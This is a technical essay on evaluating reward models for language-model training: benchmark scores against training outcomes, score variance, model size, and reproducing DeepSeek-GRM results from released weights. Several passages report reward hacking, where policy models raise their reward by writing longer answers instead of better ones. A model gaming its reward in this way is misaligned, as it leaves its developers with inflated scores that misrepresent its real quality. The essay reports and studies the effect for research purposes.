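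The nine reward models in the first row span almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, but their policy models finished within 1.2 points of one another. The best policy model came from a reward model that scored only 55.5. Across the nine, the correlation between benchmark score and training result is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero in so small a group. A developer can therefore use a benchmark to rule out a bad reward model, but above a modest level a higher score brought no further gain. The differences in training results may be larger in practice, because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run. A reward model whose policy model peaked early and then got worse would look as good as one whose policy model kept its gains.

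The last row is the more surprising one. The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 72.6, was also the best at choosing among 16 answers. But when used for training, it raised the policy model's score only from 54.1 to 54.5, barely above the 54.2 reached with a poor reward model that scored 22.1 on the benchmark. The five reward models in the last two rows have the highest benchmark scores, yet all of them produced worse policy models than the nine in the first row.

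Malik and colleagues attribute this to mismatches between the reward model and the training run. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has a different origin from the Tulu policy model, even though both descend from the same Llama base model. The two reward models trained only on Skywork data had the same origin as the policy model but had learned from different prompts than the training run used, and they did less badly. Changing the strength of the drift penalty didn't close the gap. It isn't clear why origin matters so much, but the team found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, which could distort the scores they give a policy model with a different origin.

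Other teams' experience supports the point about prompts more than the point about origin. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that when Nvidia trained a family of reasoning models, prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made training unstable or made it collapse, so they reused prompts from that data. But in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), training a Qwen policy model with a Llama-based reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, raised the policy model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 26.5% to 79.4%. A Qwen-based reward model from the same series did only slightly better (81.3%), so a difference in origin doesn't always do harm.

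This complicates comparisons between reward models of different sizes, which often also have different base models. If someone used DeepSeek-GRM-27B and its 671-billion-parameter counterpart to train a Gemma policy model, the smaller one might produce the better policy because it is also built on Gemma.

### The spread of the scores

Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks responses, but training also depends on the distances between the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow, however accurate the ranking, if a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy model is likely to write. They measure the spread as the variance of the scores over the policy model's own responses:

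$$V = \mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

Suppose two reward models, adjusted to the same overall scale, rank four responses in the same correct order. Model A gives them 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3, and model B gives them 0.31, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28. Algorithms of this kind strengthen a response in proportion to how far its score is above the average. The best response is 0.6 above the average with model A and 0.015 above it with model B, so training with model B strengthens it only 1/40 as much. The variance of model B's scores is 1/1,600 that of model A's. In the proof, the minimum training time grows with $V^{-1/3}$, so if every prompt looked like this one, the minimum would be about 12 times as long with model B.

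To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a policy model with 2.8 billion parameters, using ArmoRM's scores to stand in for true quality. They trained some of their reward models on the policy model's own responses and others on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses. They made one more by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy model's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
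|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy model's responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Learned from half of each | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Learned from UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

The perfectly accurate reward model with squeezed scores improved the policy model much more slowly than the less accurate ones did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy on UltraFeedback was −0.51, though that figure depends heavily on the artificial model in the last row. The reward model in the third row shows a more realistic problem, because it does better than the first on responses from a fixed dataset but worse on the responses it will have to score in training. Razin and colleagues found that such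 models trained policy models poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

A wide spread in a reward model's scores isn't useful unless the scores are accurate. Of the four public reward models the team tried, the one with the widest spread had the lowest RewardBench score (65.4). Training against it produced the largest rise in its own scores, but no matching gain in true quality. The best of the four also differed between policy models. The spread doesn't matter for best-of-N selection, because only the top-ranked answer counts.

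Generative reward models that give whole-number scores are especially likely to have this problem. If DeepSeek-GRM gives all of a policy model's answers to a prompt an 8, the policy model learns nothing from them. Adding up several votes makes ties rarer, so voting may help more in training than its small gains on benchmarks suggest. The version of GRPO in *Nemotron-Cascade* should also make a narrow spread of scores less harmful. It divides each score's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt, which magnifies small differences but doesn't help with exact ties.

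### Does a larger reward model train a better policy model?

Wang, Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of size. They trained scalar reward models on Qwen2.5-Instruct at 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, using the same 82,000 preference pairs. The models scored 92.0, 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2 on RewardBench, respectively. The team then used reward models from this range to train the same policy model, AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, with the same recipe each time.

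The largest reward model produced the best policy model on Arena-Hard under style control, a statistical correction for length and formatting. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy model did much better without the correction than with it. The training curves show that this happened because the policy model was raising its reward by writing longer answers. Answer lengths stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter reward model. Accuracy on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, was about 3% higher with the largest reward model than with the smallest. Code results differed by less than 1%.

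The mathematics result is weaker evidence than the one about length, because AIME25 has only 30 problems and 3 points correspond to about one problem, although the team averaged over many attempts at each. The length problem is consistent with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), which studied methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It also found over-optimisation with these methods, and the smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

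Changes to the training method can partly make up for a weaker reward model. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, training stayed stable for only 350 steps, even with a drift penalty. Wang, Lee and colleagues then averaged the loss within each answer before averaging across answers, so that long answers no longer counted for more, and squeezed extreme rewards into the range from −1 to 1. This extended stable training to 950 steps and raised the Arena-Hard score from 46.6 to 50.8. With style control, the score rose less, from 43.1 to 45.8. These changes made little difference with the 72-billion-parameter reward model and a different policy model.

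Yin and colleagues found less of a penalty for small size. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 chat prompts with three reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series:

| Reward model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.5 | 4.3 | 71.6 | 43.4 |
| 3B, Llama 3.2 | 80.3 | 54.0 | 78.6 | 41.9 |
| 4B, Qwen3 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.0 | 42.9 |
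| 8B, Llama 3.1 | 79.4 | 61.2 | 79.2 | 49.0 |

They conclude that a small reward model is enough. This holds on Arena-Hard and MATH500, even though the Qwen3 model averages about 8 points less than the largest one on standard benchmarks. But the two smaller models trail by 7 points on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for answer length, unlike the Arena-Hard figures in the table. The smaller reward models may again have encouraged longer answers, though their different base models could also explain the gap.

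There is also some evidence on DeepSeek's own method. Zhang and colleagues used five generative reward models to choose better and worse answers, then trained a language model on those pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The smaller DeepSeek-GRM-16B averages 65.2 on their five benchmarks, 14 points below their own Mix-GRM. After DPO, the language model trained on DeepSeek-GRM-16B's choices scored only 1.0 lower than the one trained on Mix-GRM's in instruction following (11.1 against 12.1) and 0.8 lower in mathematics (45.6 against 46.4). RubricRM-8B, which scores 74.7 on the benchmarks, led to a worse result in instruction following than DeepSeek-GRM-16B. These results are only weak evidence of how DeepSeek-GRM would hold up in reinforcement learning, because in DPO on a fixed set of pairs the language model can't search for bad answers that the reward model scores highly.

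A small reward model that ties with a large one on a benchmark may therefore be just as good for choosing among a few answers or for labelling pairs. For reinforcement learning, the tie is much weaker evidence that the two are equally good. In the Nvidia experiment, the smallest reward model was 3.2 points behind the largest on RewardBench, so a 4-point margin would have counted them as equal, but the policy model trained with the smallest one learned to pad its answers. The developer of a small reward model has to show that training with it doesn't have this effect.

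### Open-ended and checkable tasks

The choice of tasks can also hide a difference between reward models. Yin and colleagues compared the 8-billion-parameter reward model from the previous table with a rule-based answer checker. They varied the kind of prompt and the source of the reward while keeping the algorithm and the number of prompts fixed.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
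|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | none | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The mathematics and code scores rose by about the same amount in every run, even when the policy model saw only chat prompts and no reference answers. Training with the checker gave slightly higher scores on the hardest competition problems (14.3 against 11.7 on AIME). Chat quality varied much more between runs. It stayed low with the checker, whatever the prompts, but rose with the share of chat prompts when the reward model was used. A policy model with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

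If almost any sensible reward improves mathematics and code this much, scores on those tasks can't separate a good generalist reward model from a mediocre one. This may partly explain the plateau that Malik and colleagues found, since most tasks in their suite have checkable answers. Claims about a generalist reward model should be supported by training results on open-ended tasks.

Those results depend on which model judges them, so win rates from papers with different judges aren't comparable. Yin and colleagues first used Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge, then repeated part of the evaluation with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The chat-trained model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to 21.9, though that model still scored well above the models trained with a checker.

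### A test for a small team

A team with one eight-GPU machine can compare a small and a large reward model in a few days. Yin and colleagues needed about three hours for each training run of 60 updates with 5,000 prompts and an 8-billion-parameter reward model, though scoring with a much larger model takes longer.

The policy model can be a base model with about 4 billion parameters, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. It should be unrelated to both reward models. Qwen3-4B-Base would suit a comparison between DeepSeek-GRM-27B and a reward model built on DeepSeek-V3. If no unrelated model is available, the team can run the test twice, once with a policy model related to each reward model.

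The 5,000 training prompts should be open-ended and resemble the team's real use. If they come from the training data of just one of the reward models, that model will have an advantage. Wang, Lee and colleagues left out mathematics after finding that including it lowered AIME25 accuracy by 2%. The team should set aside another 300 prompts for monitoring and 1,000 for the final comparison.

Before any training, the team draws 16 answers to each of the 300 monitoring prompts and scores them with both reward models. This shows how often each model gives ties, how widely its scores spread and how strongly they correlate with answer length. For each prompt, an independent LLM judge then compares the answers that the two models scored highest. If the small model's choices are clearly worse, the team can stop before training.

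Otherwise, the team trains three policy models with each reward model, using the same settings but different random seeds. One such run requires scores for about 61,000 responses. A generative reward model that uses 32 votes per response would have to generate almost 2 million judgements, so the team should test it with the number of votes they could run in real use. If the reward model compares responses in lists, GRPO suits it better than an algorithm that samples a single response per prompt.

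Every ten updates, the team saves a checkpoint and records the average reward, the median answer length, the drift from the starting model and the win rate against the starting model on the monitoring prompts. The judge that compares the answers should be unrelated to both reward models, and the win rate should correct for length. With 300 prompts the margin of error is nearly 6 points, so smaller dips can't be distinguished from noise. A sensible rule is to stop a run when the win rate has fallen more than 6 points below its best while the reward is still rising, and otherwise after 60 updates. Stopping much before 20 updates would be too early, because Yin and colleagues' runs began to separate on AlpacaEval 2 only at about that point.

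For the final test, two judges compare answers from the two sets of policy models on the 1,000 unused prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points for each pair of runs. With an equivalence margin of 5 points, set beforehand, the small reward model passes if the whole confidence interval for its win rate is above 45%. The three pairs of runs show how much the result varies by chance. The team should make this comparison at each run's best checkpoint and again at its last. If the small reward model matches the large one at the best checkpoint but does worse at the last, it can replace the large one only where the team has an independent way to tell when to stop training.

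## Using released weights to verify a claim

The training test for a small team only works if the team can run both reward models as often as it likes, which usually means downloading them. Downloading the weights is also the best way to check a developer's published results, because outsiders can then run the same model on their own questions. How much they can check depends on what the developer released. DeepSeek released its small reward models but not the large one it compared them with.

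### What an outsider can do with the weights

| Check | With the paper alone | Through a paid interface | With the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the published averages | yes | yes | yes |
| Run a benchmark that the developer didn't choose | no | yes | yes |
| Repeat a result years later on the same version | no | only while the company offers that version | yes, with the same software |
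| Read the critique behind every verdict | a few examples | usually | yes |
| See the probability of every word and the model's internal states | no | a few probabilities at most | yes |

Closed judges are hard to compare against over time because their versions change. Liu and colleagues confirm in an appendix that GPT-4o's average of 71.3 combines two versions, from May and August 2024. An outsider would need both to reproduce that average, and OpenAI decides how long each stays available.

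Reading individual judgements can reveal problems that an accuracy figure doesn't show. DeepSeek's model card for the 16-billion-parameter version includes two sample judgements of five answers to a riddle. The user asks the model to "find the the mistake" and lists the numbers from 1 to 73. The numbers are all in order, and the mistake is the repeated "the". None of the five answers mentions it. The label marks the third answer, which reports finding nothing wrong, as the best.

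| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 (labeled best) | Answer 4 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judgement | 5 | 7 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Second judgement | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 14 | 10 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

The first judgement counts as correct, although its critique doesn't mention the repeated word either. The second gives a 9 to an answer based on an invented rule about the number of letters in each line. That answer also wins when the scores from the two judgements are added. A benchmark that recorded only the verdicts would show one success and one failure, but not that both critiques missed the point of the riddle.

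Reading critiques might also explain an odd result in the paper. On PPE's coding pairs, DeepSeek-GRM-27B picked the correct program 50.1% of the time with one judgement and 49.9% with 32 votes, about what guessing would give. The Bradley-Terry model that DeepSeek trained from the same base reached 68.8%. DeepSeek-GRM may misread the code, or it may often give both programs the same score, so that breaking ties at random produces about 50%. Anyone with the weights could check both explanations by reading a few dozen judgements.

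The weights also give access to the probabilities behind a score. If $p_i(s)$ is the probability that the model writes the score $s$ for response $i$ at the end of a given critique, the expected score is

$$\bar{S}_i = \sum_{s=1}^{10} s\,p_i(s)$$

Suppose the model gives two responses a 7 each. It put a probability of 0.6 on 7 and 0.4 on 8 for the first, and 0.9 on 7 and 0.1 on 6 for the second. The expected scores are 7.4 and 6.9, which breaks the tie without extra sampling. Liu and colleagues tried a related method on the LLM judge they trained as a baseline. Weighting its eight votes by probability raised its average from 67.6 to 68.1.

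Some research on reward models is possible only with released weights. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues studied ten open-weight reward models using lists of words that psychologists had sorted by meaning. Reward models based on Llama tended to favour words about agency (pursuing one's own goals), while those based on Gemma tended to favour words about communion (closeness to other people). The difference remained when the preference data and training method were the same, and the team traced it to the word probabilities of the underlying language models.

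Two reward models could therefore get the same benchmark score and still push a policy model towards different values. DeepSeek-GRM-27B is based on Gemma, while its larger counterparts are based on DeepSeek's own models, so an outsider comparing them would have good reason to check for such a difference.

### What DeepSeek released

When Liu and colleagues first published the paper in April 2025, they promised to release their models. Their revision of 25 September 2025 links to collections on Hugging Face and ModelScope, two websites that host models. The Hugging Face collection probably dates from 31 August, because its identifier begins with 68b46811, and in a common type of database identifier the first eight characters encode the creation time in seconds since the start of 1970. Outsiders therefore probably had only the published scores for almost five months.

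The Hugging Face account that hosts the models is called BBQGOD, which doesn't identify the company. The link in the paper is therefore the best evidence that the files come from the authors.

| Part of the original work | Can an outsider download it? |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM-16B and DeepSeek-GRM-27B | yes |
| Meta reward model | apparently: DeepSeek's sample code loads it from a separate repository |
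| Reward models with 236 and 671 billion parameters | no, they aren't among the released versions |
| Versions trained without one part of the method | no, they aren't among the released versions |
| Training data | only the public datasets |

For the 671-billion-parameter size, DeepSeek's model card refers readers to the general-purpose DeepSeek-V3. Someone who downloads DeepSeek-V3 and prompts it to compare responses is testing an LLM judge, not the reward model that scored 88.4 on RewardBench. Outsiders can therefore rerun only the smaller model's half of the main comparison.

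The card lists the licence of the 16-billion-parameter version as "DeepSeek". Users of the 27-billion-parameter version should also check the terms for its base model, Gemma-2-27B, because people must accept Google's licence before they can download it.

Outsiders can use the two released models to run a smaller version of the original experiment. The comparison would be fairer in one respect, because both models went through the full training. With one judgement each, the smaller model scored 82.9 on RewardBench and the larger scored 86.0. An outsider could test whether 32 votes from the smaller model close that gap, both there and on other benchmarks. The test wouldn't isolate the effect of size, because the base models differ and Liu and colleagues used a much weaker drift penalty for the smaller model (0.002 against 0.08).

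The team chose a penalty strength of 0.08 for the larger model after trying four values. With weaker penalties, the model tended to collapse on parts of RewardBench and RMB. Results on these benchmarks seem to have influenced the training, so an outside test should include some benchmarks the team didn't use.

### Checking the arithmetic first

Some errors are visible without the weights. One is the 69.0 that the paper's main table gives DeepSeek-GRM-27B on RMB with 32 votes. Only the 69.7 in DeepSeek's model card fits the published average of 71.0:

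$$\frac{88.5+65.3+60.4+69.0}{4} = 70.8, \qquad \frac{88.5+65.3+60.4+69.7}{4} \approx 71.0$$

The model's scores on the four parts of RMB were 63.9, 79.8, 58.0 and 77.0, which also average 69.7. Its score with a single judgement was 69.0, so someone probably repeated that number by mistake.

The same method reveals further problems in Liu and colleagues' published tables. With one judgement, CLoud and the LLM judge have identical scores in all four sections of RewardBench: 96.7, 69.3, 83.5 and 84.3. Two different models are very unlikely to get the same four scores to the decimal. The scores average about 83.5, which fits the LLM judge's overall score of 83.4 but not CLoud's 82.0, so CLoud's section scores were probably copied by mistake.

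The other problem affects a conclusion about which sampled judgements mattered more in fine-tuning. The team left out those written with a hint, and then those written without one, and lists averages of 68.0 and 67.4 for the resulting models. This suggests that the judgements without a hint were more useful. But the four benchmark scores behind the first figure average 67.7. If those scores are right, the difference is only 0.3 points, which is too small to support the conclusion.

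None of these corrections changes the main result. An outsider can't rerun the models in the last example, because DeepSeek didn't release them.

### An outside test of the 16-billion-parameter version

Zhang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-GRM-16B when they compared Mix-GRM with other reward models. The only benchmark that both teams report for this version is RewardBench:

| Benchmark | Liu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
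|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 82.9 | 76.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | not reported | 56.0 |
| RM-Bench | not reported | 63.5 |
| RMB | not reported | 70.8 |
| PPE | not reported | 59.1 |

The second team's RewardBench score is 6.1 points lower. Random variation between runs can't explain a gap of that size. If a rerun changes a share $f$ of the verdicts on $n$ items, and each change is as likely to help as to hurt, then 95% of reruns should land within

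$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}$$

of the original score. Even if a fifth of the verdicts on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs changed, this would be only 1.6 points.

How the teams averaged their results can't explain it either. Liu and colleagues averaged four section scores, and counting every pair equally would have given the model 82.5 instead of 82.9.

A difference in how ties were handled is a more likely cause. Liu and colleagues broke them at random. If Zhang and colleagues counted them as errors, and the model gave equal scores to 12% of the pairs, it would lose 6 points.

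Temperature may also have played a part. The sample code in DeepSeek's model card uses 1.0, while Liu and colleagues never went above 0.5 with this model, so someone who copied that code would get more random judgements than they did. For the 27-billion-parameter version, going from greedy decoding to one sample at 0.5 lowered the RewardBench score by 0.8 points.

Zhang and colleagues' general setup for RewardBench doesn't seem to be the problem. Their score for Skywork's older scalar model, 93.9, is within a point of the 93.1 that other teams report. A scalar model needs no temperature setting and no program to extract scores from text, so two teams have fewer ways to run it differently.

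The breakdown by task helps locate the disagreement. The second team gives the model 80.6 on chat. If that category combines Chat and Chat Hard, the matching figure from DeepSeek's results is 81.6, and most of the gap must come from safety, mathematics and code. Anyone with the released weights could rerun the pairs in those three categories under both tie rules and see which rule reproduces each team's scores.

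The other scores are new evidence. On RMB's pairs, the 16-billion-parameter version scores 70.8, while the 27-billion-parameter version averages 78.3. DeepSeek reports a lower RMB score of 69.0 for the larger version, but that figure isn't comparable with the 70.8 because it also includes the harder lists.

The released weights made it possible to test DeepSeek's 16-billion-parameter version on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. RM-Bench is a useful addition because DeepSeek's scoring criteria may favour long responses. The model scored lowest there of the seven existing open models compared, but the cause isn't clear because Zhang and colleagues don't report the hard comparisons separately. On precise instruction following in RewardBench 2, however, it scored 40.0, the highest of the six existing generative models.

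These results don't show how good the 27-billion-parameter version is. It has a different base model, and the 16-billion-parameter version uses only some of its parameters for each token.

### Telling a rerun from a copied score

Later papers often include DeepSeek-GRM-27B in their tables, but many of these scores are copied. The scores ReasonGRM lists for it on Chat and Reasoning exactly match those Liu and colleagues published, and ReasonGRM lists no score for it on RM-Bench, where they published none. The Skywork-Reward-V2 paper repeats the mistaken 69.0 on RMB. Neither table adds evidence about how well the model judges, and treating them as confirmation would count DeepSeek's own test three times.

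Outsiders who finished a paper before DeepSeek released the weights could only have copied their DeepSeek-GRM scores. In later papers, the clearest sign of a rerun is a result on a benchmark that DeepSeek didn't report. A score that differs from DeepSeek's by a few tenths is weaker evidence, because the difference could be a typing error. Authors can make this clear by marking which scores they measured themselves.

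### What the weights don't settle

Two people can download the same weights and still get different scores. In its model card, DeepSeek says to use version 4.41.0 or earlier of Transformers, a software library for running language models. But the card's code for the meta reward model needs a Gemma 2 component that was added to the library in version 4.42.0. That limit may suit the 16-billion-parameter version, but anyone who also wants to run the meta reward model needs a second, newer installation of the library.

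The code that extracts the scores can also affect the result. DeepSeek's sample voting code adds nothing to a response's total if its score is missing from a judgement. If a judgement of three responses ends with only two scores, the third response falls several points behind, even if the critique praised it. An evaluator should check how many judgements have missing scores and either repeat those judgements or leave them out.

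The owner of a repository can delete a model or replace it under the same name, so a tester should record the revision number and keep a copy. Other people have also published compressed versions of the 16-billion-parameter model. These may behave differently, so results from testing them may not hold for the original.

Even with the weights, outsiders can't search the private training data for benchmark questions or check what each part of the data contributed. Liu and colleagues report that leaving out the MATH data lowered the 27-billion-parameter version's score on Chat Hard from 78.3 to 70.4. That is a surprisingly large effect for mathematics data to have on trick questions in chat, but checking it would require a new training run and DeepSeek's internal data.

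Reruns also cost money. DeepSeek-GRM-27B's judgements average about 306 tokens on RewardBench. The estimates below assume that judgements are the same length on the other benchmarks and that one chip generates 1,000 tokens per second when it runs many judgements in parallel.

| Rerun of DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Judgements | Tokens written | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, one judgement per item | 2,985 | 0.9 million | 0.25 |
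| RewardBench, 32 votes | 95,520 | 29 million | 8 |
| All four benchmarks, one judgement per item | about 53,000 | 16 million | 4.5 |
| All four benchmarks, 32 votes | about 1.7 million | 516 million | 143 |

Processing the prompts and running the meta reward model add to these figures. Still, a tester can begin with the shortest run, which takes about a quarter of an hour. With greedy decoding, the result should be within a few tenths of the published 86.0. If it isn't, the tester should find out why before running 32 votes or trying a new benchmark. Otherwise, a low score on the new benchmark could come from a wrong setting.

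Few people may test a model even when its weights are available. Hugging Face counted 213 downloads of the 16-billion-parameter version in one month, and no hosting company in its network offered the model ready to run.

### What a release should contain

A developer who wants outsiders to be able to check a comparison should publish the following:

| Item | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Weights of every model in the comparison, including the larger one and any meta reward model | rerunning both sides |
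| A fixed revision number and a licence for each model | knowing which files the developer tested and who may use them |
| The full prompt, temperature, number of votes, tie rule and code that extracts the scores | getting the same score from the same weights |
| Versions of all software, and the type of chip | ruling out differences in installation |
| A few test inputs with the expected outputs | finding a faulty installation within minutes |
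| The training data, or at least a list of its sources | searching for benchmark questions |
| Every model's raw output and verdict on every item | paired tests and new calculations without a rerun |

If the developer can't publish private training data, it could publish a hash of every sequence of, say, 13 words in that data. Outsiders could hash a benchmark the same way and look for matches without reading the data.

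The raw judgements for 32 votes on RewardBench would take up about 120 megabytes, so an archive of them is easy to provide. Each entry should record the item, the order of the responses, the full text of the judgement and the scores that the program extracted. A reader can then recalculate the result for any smaller number of votes or under another tie rule.

Archived verdicts matter most for models that nobody outside the company can run, such as a withdrawn version of GPT-4o or DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter reward model. If DeepSeek published that reward model's verdicts on the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench, anyone could run the 27-billion-parameter version on the same pairs and compare the two with a paired test.
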